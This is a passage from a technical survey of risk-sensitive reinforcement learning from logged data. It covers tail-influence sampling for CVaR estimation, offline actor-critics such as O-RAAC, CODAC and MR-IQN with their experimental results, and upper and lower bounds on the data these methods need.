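This difference between the tail and the mean disappears if fewer than a fraction α of episodes fall short of the best possible return, x*. The worst fraction α then contains all of those episodes, with best-possible returns making up the rest, so

CVaR = (mean return − (1 − α)x*) / α

For success/failure returns, this is the earlier formula, 1 − p/α. Every transition's influence on the CVaR is 1/α times its influence on the mean, so the same pairs dominate both errors. In the running log, the hazardous state also accounts for 48% of the variance of the mean return. With such returns, an evaluator doesn't need a tail-specific rule for collecting data.

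A small penalty in most episodes is enough to break this condition. We also can't confirm from the log that the condition holds, because the 95% interval for the failure rate extends above 1%. If the true rate is above 1%, the CVaR and every influence are 0. At exactly 1%, the low quantile is at the point where it switches from 1 to 0, and the normal approximation behind the variance formula fails. The theorem excludes that case by requiring a positive margin between α and the nearest jump in cumulative probability.

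### Choosing where to sample

An evaluator who can restart a simulator from any state can choose the counts. The variance is lowest when each pair's count is proportional to its σ, a rule called Neyman allocation. For the three-pair example, the 2,000 transitions would include 129 from the hazardous state instead of 10, and the variance would fall by 42%.

Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS) has to estimate σ first. It draws a pilot sample with the same number of transitions from every pair and computes the influences. It then divides most of the remaining budget in proportion to the estimated σ and spreads a small share equally over all pairs. The final estimate uses only the transitions drawn after the pilot. As the budget grows, the mean squared error approaches that of sampling with σ known from the start, even when the pilot's transitions count toward the budget.

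Bourigault and colleagues caution that this limit applies to a fixed environment and does not hold uniformly as events become rarer. For any budget, there is an environment in which the decisive failure is rare enough for the pilot to miss. A pilot with 40 draws misses an outcome of 1% probability 67% of the time, and one with 101 draws misses it 36% of the time. In a version of the ten-action example where every action had a 1% chance of a zero reward and equal sampling was optimal, TIS with pilots of these sizes had 5.4 and 4.3 times the squared error of equal sampling. When only one action mattered, and it gave a zero reward 10% of the time, TIS had 0.22 and 0.16 times the squared error of equal sampling.

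The same problem occurs in experiments that compare two treatments. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that the rule can do worse than an even split, particularly when outcomes are heavy-tailed. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) adds that a small pilot can lead the rule to assign the entire main sample to one treatment, even though outcomes vary under both.

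As a safeguard, anchored TIS averages the influence-based shares with shares based on estimated visit frequencies. Every pair then gets at least half of what either rule would give it, so the variance given by the formula is at most twice that of the better rule. The protection is weak for a pair that the policy rarely visits and that appears to have little influence in the pilot, because both rules give it a small share.

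### Reused transitions against whole episodes

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) shows when reusing transitions helps to estimate a mean. In its example, an online shop tests 100 page designs that all lead to the same checkout page. Estimating the checkout's sale rate from all customers greatly reduces the noise in each design's estimate, but introduces bias if the design affects who buys at the checkout. The gain depends on how many visits to later states come from episodes that did not pass through the state of interest. If every episode starts in that state, there is no gain, which is why the three-pair example had the same error as the plug-in estimate.

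With CVaR, the critic has another advantage over averaging whole episodes. Two episodes can reach the same state with different rewards so far, and so with different remaining thresholds. Averaging whole episodes uses each continuation only with the rewards that came before it in its own episode, whereas the critic combines it with every path that led to that state. The critic gains further if the same pair occurs at several steps.

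The clearest test used CliffWalking, a grid where an agent walks beside a cliff and slips sideways two times in three. Episodes had 20 steps, the tail level was 10%, and the policy could reach 149 pairs. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated CVaR over 500 runs, multiplied by 1,000. For methods that needed a pilot, the pilot counted toward the same budget.

| Method | 50 transitions per pair | 400 transitions per pair |
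|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 1,683 | 217 |
| Averaging whole episodes | 65.9 | 7.95 |
| Estimated visit frequencies | 35.8 | 3.19 |
| True visit frequencies | 26.3 | 2.74 |
| Estimated influence on the mean | 27.4 | 2.31 |
| TIS | 29.6 | 1.88 |

With the larger budget, TIS had a 41% lower error than sampling by estimated visit frequencies and a 76% lower error than whole episodes. For a fixed log, the more relevant comparison is between whole episodes and true visit frequencies, because both sample pairs roughly as often as the policy visits them. Sampling by true visit frequencies, which reuses transitions, had a 66% lower error than whole episodes. Part of this reduction may come from fixed counts and known action probabilities, which whole episodes lack. Equal sampling also reuses transitions but did far worse than whole episodes, so reuse does not make up for a poor allocation of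 samples.

Even the smaller budget equals 372 episodes, with about 37 in the tail, so this was not a test with five failures.

The inventory experiments simulated a shop's stock over eight periods with occasional supply disruptions. Bourigault and colleagues fixed 18 cases in advance, with disruption probabilities of 1%, 4% or 12%, three sizes of loss and two ordering policies. The critic learned each period separately, so could not share data between periods. At the largest budget, TIS had a lower error than whole-episode sampling and visit-based sampling in all 18 cases. The median error relative to equal sampling was 0.61 for TIS, 0.93 for visit-based sampling and 2.56 for whole-episode sampling.

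In the language-model experiments, a model answered a question and then repeatedly reviewed its answer. Each review prompt contained only the question, the latest answer, a confidence level and an instruction, so the same prompt could recur at different steps. Each query drew a response from stored probabilities. On 50 multiple-choice questions with six calls each, plain TIS did worse than equal sampling for two of six models, because some pilots missed influential outcomes. Anchored TIS had only 6% to 9% of the error of equal sampling for all six models, and it beat sampling whole episodes for five. With four or six calls, fitting each step separately instead of sharing data between steps raised the error of plain TIS by a factor of about 4 to 10.

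Results on 50 questions about company finances depended on how often the model failed. For Phi-4-mini, a small model with fairly variable answers, the error of anchored TIS was 29% to 64% of that from sampling whole episodes in six-call workflows. For Qwen3-4B, whose answers were nearly deterministic, the error of anchored TIS was 1.6 to 3.6 times that from sampling whole episodes in three-call workflows. The Qwen3-4B case is the one most like a log with very few failures. Many pilots showed no variation, so plain TIS sampled almost equally, and the anchor only partly corrected this.

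On the finance questions, the anchored mixture worked better with influence on the mean than with tail influence in 15 of 16 comparisons, as expected when failures are rarer than α. Bourigault and colleagues also tested a rule that uses the pilot to choose between the two mixtures, based on how much their influence shares differ. It chose the better mixture, or one that was not clearly worse, in 141 of 148 cases. Four of the seven errors came from the nearly deterministic model, where estimates from small pilots showed a large difference between tail and mean influence that did not exist.

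## Offline actor-critics that optimise a learned tail: O-RAAC, CODAC and their successors

A learner that searches for a good policy compares many tail estimates and acts on the best one, which adds further error. Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and the log contains 100 examples of each. The true 1% CVaR of every action is 0. As calculated earlier, each action has a 37% chance of having no logged failures, in which case its estimated CVaR is 1. At least one of the ten will have no logged failures 99% of the time, so the learner will almost always pick an action that looks safe but has the worst possible CVaR. The highest of the ten estimates averages 0.99, compared with 0.37 for a single action. With 1,000 examples of each action, the highest estimate still averages 0.45.

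Uneven coverage can mislead the learner even when one action is safer than the other. Suppose one action has a failure rate of 0.2% and 1,000 logged examples, and another has a failure rate of 1% and only 20 examples. The second action will have no logged failures in 82% of such datasets, and it will look safer than the first in about 71% of them.

CODAC and O-RAAC are both actor-critics, which train an actor to choose actions that a critic rates highly. In *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) note that optimisation favours actions with noisy estimates. Their algorithm, CODAC, lowers the predicted returns of actions that are rare in the log. O-RAAC, by Armengol Urpí and colleagues, instead keeps the policy close to the logged actions.

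### How O-RAAC stays near the log

O-RAAC trains three neural networks together on batches of logged transitions. The first is an imitation model, which learns to generate actions like those in the log for any given state. The second is the actor, which adds a correction ξ to a generated action b:

action = b + λ · ξ(s, b)

The constant λ limits the size of the correction. The third network is a quantile critic that takes the quantile level as an input. For each transition, the program draws 32 random levels for the predictions and 32 for the bootstrapped targets, which use the current actor's action at the next state. To update the actor, it draws eight levels between 0 and α, averages the critic's outputs at those levels to estimate the CVaR, and adjusts ξ to raise that estimate.

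With λ near 0, the policy only imitates the log. With λ near 1, it can choose actions for which the critic has no data. Values between 0.05 and 0.5 worked best. Removing the imitation model lowered the 10% CVaR from 214 to −55 on one simulated running task.

However, staying near the log does not ensure enough data about the tail. In the ten-action example, all ten actions appear in the log equally often. If the actor can reach them, it will still prefer one that happens to have no logged failures.

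### CODAC's penalty

CODAC adds a penalty to the critic's training. In the simplest version that the theory covers, each predicted quantile q minimises

w · c₀ · q + (q − target)²

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives q = target − w·c₀/2. Each update therefore lowers every quantile of a state-action pair by the same amount, c = w·c₀/2. The factor c₀ depends on how common the action is:

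c₀ = (μ − β) / β

Here β is the action's share of the logged actions in that state, and μ is its probability under a comparison policy that favours high predicted returns. If β is 1% and μ is 10%, c₀ is 9. If the action is more common in the log than under the comparison policy, c₀ is negative and the critic raises its quantiles. The theory requires a positive c₀, so Ma and colleagues suggest adding the same constant to c₀ for every state-action pair.

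The full algorithm approximates this penalty with neural networks. Like O-RAAC, it uses a modified quantile loss that squares small errors, which changes what the critic learns. CODAC treats errors of up to 1 as small, so with returns of 0 for failure and 1 for success, it would square every error. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the prediction for the 1% quantile would converge to 0.67, although the true quantile is 1. The effect is minor in the robot tasks below, where a single reward penalty is 30 or more.

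### The lower-bound theorem

CODAC's main theorem concerns a critic that stores a separate distribution for each state-action pair. For a pair with n visits, let

Δ = (1/ζ) · √(5S ln(4SA/δ) / n)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ζ is the lowest density of returns anywhere in their range. With probability at least 1 − δ, every quantile at every logged state satisfies

true quantile ≥ learned quantile + min(c − Δ)/(1 − γ)

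The minimum is over all state-action pairs. If the penalty c is at least Δ for every pair, each learned quantile is a lower bound on the true quantile, so the learned CVaR is also a lower bound on the true CVaR at every tail level.

The proof bounds the errors in the observed rewards and transition probabilities, which together bound the error in the share of targets below any given return. Dividing this bound by the minimum density ζ gives a quantile error of at most Δ. Each update adds that error and subtracts the penalty, and bootstrapping multiplies the difference by up to 1/(1 − γ). Without a penalty, this gives the earlier bound of Δ/(1 − γ) for the fixed point of the logged data, with Δ taken at the least-visited state-action pair.

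Ma and colleagues also give an upper limit on the true quantile, using max(c − Δ), and conclude that the lower bound is tight. The term max(c − Δ) can't be correct, because if c equalled Δ for every pair, the two limits would coincide and the learned quantiles would be exactly right for any log. Allowing for sampling errors in the other direction gives max(c + Δ) instead.

The theorem also requires a lot of data, and the log must contain every action at every state it visits. Suppose returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that ζ = 1, and there are 50 states and four actions. With 1,000 visits to each state-action pair, Δ is 1.56 at 95% confidence, which is more than the range of returns. For γ = 0.99, Δ/(1 − γ) falls below 1 only after about 24 million visits to each pair.

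### A rare outcome missing from a common action

The theorem accounts for unseen outcomes only through ζ, the minimum density. With success/failure returns, no returns lie between 0 and 1, so ζ is 0 and Δ is infinite. Rare catastrophes also make Δ very large. If returns can be as low as −100 but only one in 10,000 is below 0, ζ is at most one in a million, and Δ is at least a million times as large as it would be with ζ = 1. A penalty that large would give a valid lower bound, but the bound would be useless for choosing between actions.

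The penalty that CODAC uses in practice depends on how often an action appears in the log, not on how many bad outcomes the log might have missed. In the ten-action example, β is 10% for every action. The comparison policy chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their average predicted return. That average is 1 for an action with no logged failures and about 0.99 for a typical one, so the lucky action has a μ of about 10.1% and a c₀ of about 0.01. With w = 1, the penalty lowers the lucky action's quantiles by 0.005, but its estimated CVaR is too high by 1.

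CODAC does correct the error in the example with uneven coverage. The action with 20 examples has a β of 2% and a μ of about 50%, so c₀ is about 24 and the penalty lowers that action's quantiles by 12. The learner would then choose the action with 1,000 examples.

### The 2021 experiments

Both papers used D4RL, a public collection of offline data sets from simulated robots. Armengol Urpí and colleagues made the tasks risky by adding random penalties to the rewards. The HalfCheetah robot had a 10% chance of a penalty of 70 at each step when it exceeded a speed limit. The Hopper and Walker2d robots had the same chance of a penalty when they leaned too far, with a penalty of 50 for Hopper and 30 for Walker2d. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps for HalfCheetah and 500 for the others.

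The table shows the 10% CVaR after training on data from a moderately good policy. CQL is an earlier offline method that penalises predictions of the mean.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAAC, reported by Armengol Urpí and colleagues | 214 | 1,416 | 751 |
| O-RAAC, reported by Ma and colleagues | 91 | 768 | 663 |
| CODAC, trained for CVaR | −28 | 976 | 902 |
| CODAC, trained for the mean | −42 | 953 | 1,159 |
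| CQL | −15 | 693 | 1,344 |

O-RAAC's score on Hopper was almost twice as high in its own paper as in the CODAC paper, so which method looks better depends on which figure is used. CODAC did much better than O-RAAC on more varied data from a policy's training history. Training CODAC for CVaR gave a higher CVaR than training it for the mean on only five of the nine robot data sets.

The scores are also tail estimates based on few episodes. Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested each trained policy on 100 episodes, the worst ten of which formed the tail. Ma and colleagues used ten episodes, so the reported CVaR was the return of the worst one, averaged over five training runs. If returns are normally distributed, the worst of ten is on average 0.22 standard deviations above the true 10% CVaR, and its standard deviation across tests is 0.59 times that of the returns. On Walker2d, the CVaR of 902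 had a standard deviation of 492 across training runs.

Neither procedure was entirely offline. Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the policy on 20 new episodes at regular intervals during training and kept the version with the best CVaR, an estimate that depended on only two of the 20 episodes. Ma and colleagues used new episodes to tune the strength of the penalty. An operator who has only the log would have to make these choices from the same sparse tail data.

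The penalties were also fairly common. Armengol Urpí and colleagues divided the HalfCheetah log into 200-step segments, which had a mean return of 344 and a 10% CVaR of 9. If the returns were roughly normal, their standard deviation was about 190. If penalties caused all of this variation, there would be about eight per segment, or 40,000 per million transitions. At that rate, nearly every segment would contain a penalty and the worst segments would contain more of them, so a critic could learn about the tail from ordinary segments. In the running log, by contrast, 995 of the 1,000 episodes contain no failure.

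The PointMass task in the CODAC paper used a log closer to a sparse one. A point moved towards a goal, and each step inside a circular region had a 10% chance of a penalty of 50. The log contained only 100 episodes, all from the training of a risk-neutral agent. After training, that agent spent 94 steps in the region over 100 test episodes. If it had spent as many steps there during training, the log would contain about nine penalties.

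When trained for CVaR, CODAC learned to avoid the region completely and achieved a 10% CVaR of −15, compared with −64 for O-RAAC. This is a good result from little data, but it does not show that the critic estimated the tail well, because the policy that avoided the region also had the highest mean return. An accurate estimate of the mean would have favoured it too.

A larger version with a four-legged robot used 5,000 episodes, so by the same calculation its log would contain thousands of penalties. CODAC's 10% CVaR was better than O-RAAC's (−687 against −1,247), but its policy still spent 348 steps in the risky region over 100 episodes.

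### Guarding against an inaccurate critic

In *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo and Woo (2025) try to allow for errors in the estimated return distribution. Their algorithm, MR-IQN, trains several critics and, for each action, takes the lowest mean μ and the highest standard deviation σ they predict. It then pools the critics' quantiles and measures each critic's distance from the pooled distribution. The largest distance determines how far the true distribution might be from the most pessimistic critic's estimate. The actor maximises the worst CVaR among distributions within that distance of the estimate that have mean μ and standard deviation σ, while a second term keeps its actions close to the logged ones.

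For CVaR, the worst case has the form

μ − ρσ · √((1 − α)/α)

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the allowed distance. At α = 1%, the worst case can be almost ten standard deviations below the mean.

This protection depends on the critics disagreeing. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) use a similar group of critics in *RACER*, an online method for off-road driving. They explain that training makes the critics agree only on the data they have seen, so the critics should disagree about unfamiliar actions. But if a common action has no logged failures, well-trained critics will all predict a return of 1 with no variation, and the worst-case CVaR will also be 1. If the critics all reproduce the running log's five failures in 1,000 episodes, the worst case cannot fall below 0.29, whatever distance the method allows, even though the exact 95% interval for the true CVaR extends to 0.

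The next table compares the methods on simulated currency and stock trading and on flying a drone through obstacles. Each column shows the CVaR that the methods were trained to maximise.

| Method | Currency, 50% | Currency, 10% | Stocks, 10% | Drone, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-IQN | 557 | 31 | 10.4 | 291 |
| MR-IQN without the worst case | 454 | 0 | 8.7 | 266 |
| CODAC | 250 | −4 | 4.0 | −426 |
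| O-RAAC | −100 | −48 | 7.9 | −88 |

The worst-case calculation improved the score in every column, but most of MR-IQN's advantage in currency trading came from two changes to the critic. At the 50% level, the score was 154 with neither the calculation nor the critic changes. The critic changes alone raised it to 454, and adding the worst-case calculation raised it to 557, with a standard deviation of 173 across training runs. At the 10% level, adding the calculation raised the score by 31, which was less than the standard deviations of about 35. Each trained policy was tested on 1,000 episodes, but all of them came from the same ten months of prices.

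Yoo and Woo also tried a version of the PointMass task with zero-mean random noise in place of the penalty, and both CODAC and O-RAAC failed to avoid the noisy region. Yoo and Woo partly blame CODAC's assumption about the density of returns. This is doubtful, because the original task's fixed penalties fit that assumption no better, and CODAC avoided the region in that task. The noise also gave the agent less reason to detour, since it did not lower the average reward, whereas the original penalty lowered it by 5 per step.

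### Optimising the static measure

O-RAAC and CODAC apply CVaR to the return from each state onward, ignoring earlier rewards. In general, this optimises neither the static CVaR of the whole episode nor the iterated CVaR. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, instead optimise static spectral risk measures of the whole episode's return. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the return's quantiles that gives worse quantiles at least as much weight as better ones. Examples include CVaR and a mixture of CVaR and the mean.

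For CVaR, the algorithm alternates between setting the threshold b to the critic's α-quantile of the return Z at the start of the episode and training the policy to maximise the expected value of b − (b − Z)⁺/α. The policy's inputs include the rewards so far and the accumulated discount, which determine the remaining budget. If each step is exact, the CVaR never falls from one round to the next.

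With sparse data, an error in b can remove the incentive to avoid failures. Suppose a failure returns 0, a success returns 1, and α = 1%. If the critic estimates a failure rate below 1%, b is 1 and every failure lowers the objective. If it estimates a rate above 1%, b is 0 and the objective is 0 for every policy. Including the mean in the objective keeps some incentive to reduce failures, and Moghimi and Ku used such a mixture in most of their offline tests.

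The table shows CVaR scores for offline training on a simulated HIV treatment and the three robot tasks. A random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. TD3BC and AWAC are risk-neutral methods that Moghimi and Ku extended.

| Method | HIV, 10% | HalfCheetah, 20% | Hopper, 20% | Walker2d, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC with the static measure | 43.7 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 81.9 |
| TD3BC | 37.3 | 43.2 | 56.6 | 69.8 |
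| AWAC with the static measure | 10.3 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 43.1 |
| AWAC | 3.5 | 36.5 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| CODAC | 10.9 | 14.2 | 26.3 | 3.3 |
| O-RAAC | 1.9 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 6.5 |

The static versions beat O-RAAC and CODAC in all but one comparison, but the risk-neutral methods also won all but one. The fairer comparison is between each static version and the method it extends. The static measure raised the CVaR in only five of those eight cases, and on Hopper it lowered the CVaR for both methods. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates of the low quantiles may be responsible.

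They also trained investment policies on 16 years of daily prices and tested them on the next four years. Training for the 20% CVaR alone raised the test score from 0.8 to 33.2, but with a standard deviation of 40.6 across training runs. Episodes lasted 63 trading days, so the four test years contained only about 16 non-overlapping episodes, with about three in the tail, and simulating more episodes from those years cannot add another market crash.

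### Did anyone measure the error in the tail?

The main results in all four papers are the returns of trained policies, which do not show how accurately the critic estimated the tail. A policy can do well with a poor estimate if the estimate ranks the actions correctly, or if staying close to the logged actions is enough to keep it safe. None of the main tests used a tail level below 10%.

Yoo and Woo measured the error in predicted distributions directly, but only for artificial normal distributions. They trained networks to output the quantiles of a normal distribution from its mean and standard deviation. The average distance between predicted and true quantiles was 2.23 with a standard quantile network and 0.06 with their improved one. The test involved no bootstrapping or rare failures, and the average over all quantile levels gives little weight to the tail.

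Ma and colleagues came closest to a direct test. On Walker2d, they compared each critic's 10% CVaR with returns from 100 simulated episodes from each of ten starting states. When trained on the varied data, CODAC's critic predicted a CVaR of 60, compared with 86 in simulation. When trained on a mixture of moderately good and expert data, it predicted −128, compared with 265. CODAC's critic underestimated the CVaR in both cases, as intended, but by much more on the mixture. O-RAAC's critic overestimated the CVaR, especially on the varied data. In a version of that task without random penalties, it predicted a mean return of about 770,000, compared with 118 in simulation.

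## How much data a risk-averse policy needs: upper and lower bounds

Theoretical bounds address how much data a risk-averse learner needs in general, which experiments with offline actor-critics do not show. An upper bound gives a number of episodes that is enough for a particular algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy in every environment of some class. A lower bound gives a number below which every algorithm fails in at least one environment. If both bounds grow at the same rate when the tail shrinks, no algorithm can improve on that rate.

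### Two success rates that look alike

Wang, Kallus and Sun start from two distributions in which the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The failure rates are α and α − ε, so the CVaRs at level α are 0 and ε/α. The difference in CVaR is therefore 1/α times the difference in failure rates.

At α = 1%, for example, failure rates of 1% and 0.5% give CVaRs of 0 and 0.5. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 episodes from a policy and knows that its failure rate is one of these two. The log contains ten failures on average if the rate is 1% and five if it is 0.5%. The best rule is to accept the policy if the log contains seven failures or fewer. With this rule, the analyst accepts the dangerous policy 22% of the time and rejects the safer one 13% of the time. Reducing both errors to 5% takes about 3,300 episodes.

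The general rate follows from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one episode provides, on average, for telling two distributions apart. Here it is roughly ε²/(2α), so n episodes provide evidence of about nε²/(2α). A reliable decision requires this total to reach some constant, so n must be of order α/ε². Writing Δ = ε/α for the difference in CVaR gives

n of order 1/(αΔ²)

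Wang, Kallus and Sun use this argument to bound the regret of an online learner that chooses among A actions in each of K episodes. Regret is the gap between the best action's CVaR and the chosen action's CVaR, summed over all episodes. Every learner has an expected regret of at least √((A − 1)K/α)/(24e) in some environment, where e ≈ 2.718. Their algorithm, Bernstein-UCB, matches this bound up to constant and logarithmic factors for any returns between 0 and 1. A learner therefore needs about A/(αΔ²) episodes to get an average gap below Δ.

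With ten actions, α = 1% and Δ = 0.1, that expression equals 100,000. Once the constants are included, the lower bound rules out success only below about 21 episodes, while the guarantee for Bernstein-UCB requires about 1.3 billion at 95% confidence. This gap is too wide to show how much data a particular problem needs, although the theory does establish how that amount must grow.

### What continuous returns change

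For multi-step environments, Wang, Kallus and Sun prove a similar lower bound by constructing a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to its own final state. Choosing a policy is then the same as choosing among a very large number of actions. With S states, the bound is of order √(SAK/α). The general guarantee for their multi-step algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, is of order √(SAK)/α, which implies that the number of episodes needed grows as 1/α² instead of 1/α.

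The difference comes from the threshold b in the CVaR formula. When b is the true low quantile, the shortfall (b − Z)⁺ has variance at most α. But the algorithm has to estimate b, and if the estimate is too high, many more returns fall below it and the variance can be much larger.

CVaR-UCBVI attains the 1/α rate if every policy has continuous returns with a density of at least p_min. The CVaR formula then curves enough around its maximum that any threshold that gives a nearly maximal value is nearly correct. Success/failure returns violate this condition, and Wang, Kallus and Sun show that no estimator can reliably identify a quantile at a jump. Bernstein-UCB doesn't need to identify this quantile, but in 2023 Wang, Kallus and Sun left open whether a multi-step algorithm could also work without identifying it.

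Even with continuous returns, the better rate may appear only in enormous data sets. The guarantee has a second term that grows more slowly with K but is divided by α√p_min. With ten states, two actions, five steps, α = 1% and p_min = 1 (the most favourable value for returns between 0 and 1), this second term is larger than the first until about 2.5 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

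### A remaining budget as part of the state

An offline learner faces the same statistical problem but cannot choose its data. For static CVaR, it must also keep track of the rewards so far, as an example from Wang, Lyu and colleagues shows. An episode first gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent reaches the same state either way, then chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1.5 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise.

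At α = 25%, policies that ignore the first payment achieve a CVaR of at most 0.5. A better policy takes the certain 0.5 after a first payment of 1 and gambles after a first payment of 0. Its return is 1.5 with probability 7/8 and 0 with probability 1/8, so its CVaR is 0.75.

The budget method finds this policy by starting with a budget of 1.5 and subtracting each reward. After a payment of 1, the remaining budget is 0.5, which the certain option covers exactly. After a payment of 0, the budget is still 1.5, so the certain option would leave a shortfall of 1, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.375.

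Once the budget is part of the state, the objective is an ordinary expectation, and a program can work backwards from the end of the episode. An episode that ends with an unspent budget b has a value of −b/α, or 0 if b is negative. At each earlier step, the estimated value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a, b) = average of V(s′, b − r) − penalty

The average is over the logged next states s′, and r is the logged reward. V(s′, b − r) is the value of the best action at the next step. After reaching the first step, the program picks the starting budget with the highest b + V.

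A program can only try a finite grid of budgets. Rounding to a grid with spacing ς adds at most (1 + 1/α)ς to the error in CVaR, under an assumption about how close the best budget on the grid is to the best one overall. Keeping this added error below 0.05 at α = 1% takes about 10,000 budgets between 0 and 5. If returns only record success or failure, the budgets 0 and 1 are enough.

### The penalty for thin data

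The penalty makes the program pessimistic about actions with little data. For a state-action pair with N logged visits at a given step, it is

(2H/α) · √(2 ln(SAHK/δ)/N)

where H is the number of steps and K the number of episodes. Bernstein-UCB uses a similar allowance with the opposite sign, because an online learner benefits from trying uncertain actions. An offline learner can't try them, so it needs a reason in the log to choose them.

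For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, Wang, Lyu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's CVaR falls short of the best possible one by at most

(4H²/α) · √(2C*S ln(SAHK/δ)/K)

plus the rounding error, with probability at least 1 − δ. Each of the H steps contributes a penalty proportional to H/α. The coverage coefficient C* appears because the best policy may visit a pair up to C* times as often as the log does. If C* doubles, the learner needs twice as many episodes.

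The proof replaces the number of visits to each state-action pair with its expected value, which is unreliable when that value is near zero. It also counts one best action per state, although the best action can depend on the budget, as in the gamble example. Correcting this replaces S with the number of state-action pairs that the best policy uses, which can be as high as SA.

The table applies the original formula to a small problem with ten states, two actions, five steps and C* = 2. The goal is a policy whose CVaR is within 0.5 of the best at 95% confidence, for success/failure returns. For comparison, the second column extends the two-distribution argument to a log. If the learner must choose between two similar actions in each of S equally likely states, and the log contains the uncertain action in one of every C* visits, it needs about C*S/(αΔ²) episodes.

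| Tail level | Two-distribution rate | Upper bound without constants and logarithms | Full upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 5 million | 4.8 billion |
| 1% | 8,000 | 500 million | 550 billion |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 50 billion | 63 trillion |

Under the two-distribution rate, each row needs ten times as many episodes as the one above, but under the upper bound it needs at least a hundred times as many. The penalty causes the 1/α² growth because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the small variance of rare shortfalls. A variance-based penalty like that of CVaR-UCBVI might improve the rate, but probably only under a similar continuity condition.

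With a log of 1,000 episodes, the penalty in this problem is at least 170, even for a state-action pair that every episode visits. One step's reward can raise a value by at most 1/α, or 100, so every estimate falls to the algorithm's floor, which is the value of earning nothing more. All actions then have equal estimates, and the algorithm chooses among them arbitrarily. With a smaller penalty, tuned as in CODAC, the data would influence the choice, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

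Wang, Lyu and colleagues also give a version for large state spaces, where the transitions and rewards are linear in d known features. The error still contains the factor H²/α, but it depends on d and on how well the log covers the features instead of on the number of states. If each state-action pair has its own feature, this version is looser than the original by a factor of about SA.

### A lower bound that is zero for CVaR

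The same paper offers a lower bound for a whole family of risk measures, including static and iterated CVaR. Each measure corresponds to a utility function u, which for CVaR is u(t) = t/α when t is negative and 0 otherwise. The bound is of order

[u(ρH − b₁) − u(−b₁)] · √(C*SH/K)

Here ρ is a fraction chosen in advance, and b₁ is the value of b between 0 and ρH that maximises

b + u(ρH − b)/(2H) + (1 − 1/(2H)) · u(−b)

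For CVaR, the middle term is 0 throughout this range, and u(−b) equals −b/α. The expression becomes

b · [1 − (1 − 1/(2H))/α]

If α is below 1 − 1/(2H), the bracket is negative and the maximum is at b₁ = 0. The leading factor is then u(ρH) − u(0) = 0, so the lower bound is zero. The bound is therefore zero at every tail level below 90% with five steps, and below 99% with 50 steps.

This is because, in the proof's environments, the agent earns rewards only after reaching a good state, and its choices slightly change the probability of getting there. Whatever the agent does, at least 37% of episodes never leave the ordinary states and have return 0. Every policy therefore has a static CVaR of 0 at tail levels up to 37%, so there is nothing to learn. A lower bound for CVaR needs environments where the hard decisions affect rare failures rather than the frequency of good outcomes.

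The bound is therefore uninformative at the usual tail levels. The two-distribution argument gives an informative bound there because it puts the failure rates close to α. For static CVaR with a fixed log, this leaves a gap between the lower bound's 1/α and the upper bound's 1/α². The bounds also differ in how they depend on the number of steps.

### Iterated CVaR and the states a log misses

Pessimistic value iteration for iterated CVaR needs no budget and subtracts a penalty at each step of the recursion. Wang, Lyu and colleagues state a bound for it, again of order (H²/α)·√(C*S/K), but it cannot hold for small α.

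In one example, an episode has three random moves, each of which leads to a worse state with probability α and otherwise to certain success. After three bad moves, the agent chooses between an action that always succeeds and one that always fails. Iterated CVaR counts only the worst fraction α of outcomes at each move, so the value at the start is 1 if the agent would choose the successful action and 0 otherwise. If the behaviour policy picks both actions equally often, C* is only 2. But an episode reaches this choice with probability α³, so a log needs about 1/α³ episodes to include it even once, whereas the stated bound implies that on the order of 1/α² episodes are enough.

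The error is in a lemma that bounds the difference between two CVaRs by the difference between the corresponding averages. If an estimate is wrong by 1 in a state that the agent reaches with probability α, the average changes by α, but the CVaR can change by 1. A correct bound would have to measure coverage under the reweighted distribution that iterated CVaR uses, where bad transitions can be up to 1/α times as likely at each step as in the environment.

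An evaluator with a simulator can avoid this problem by sampling the rare states directly. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) assume the same number of independent samples for every state-action pair. Episodes have unlimited length, and the effective horizon is T = 1/(1 − γ), so returns lie between 0 and T. The table gives the total number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

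| Tail level | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| At least γ | SAT³/ε² | SAT³/ε² |
| Below γ, but not shrinking as T grows | SAT⁴/ε² | SAT⁴/ε² |
| At most 1/T | SAT⁴/(αε²) | SAT⁴/(α²ε²) |

In the top row, α is close to 1 and the problem is no harder than maximising the mean. The lower bounds for smaller α again come from pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart, in which the probability of reaching the rewarding state is close to 1 − α.

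At small tail levels α, the upper bound is still larger than the lower bound by a factor of 1/α. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, α = 1% and an allowed error of 5 (half the range of returns), the lower bound is 800,000 samples and the upper bound is 80 million.

Part of the gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Deng and colleagues use to bound the one-step CVaR errors. The bound by Kagrecha and colleagues for a plain sample is smaller at low tail levels. With the same contraction argument, it gives a sample size of order SAT⁴/(αε²) for estimating the best achievable value. Under the standard argument, finding a policy that nearly achieves this value can take T² times as much data, so part of the gap remains for learning a policy.

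### When only the worst next state matters

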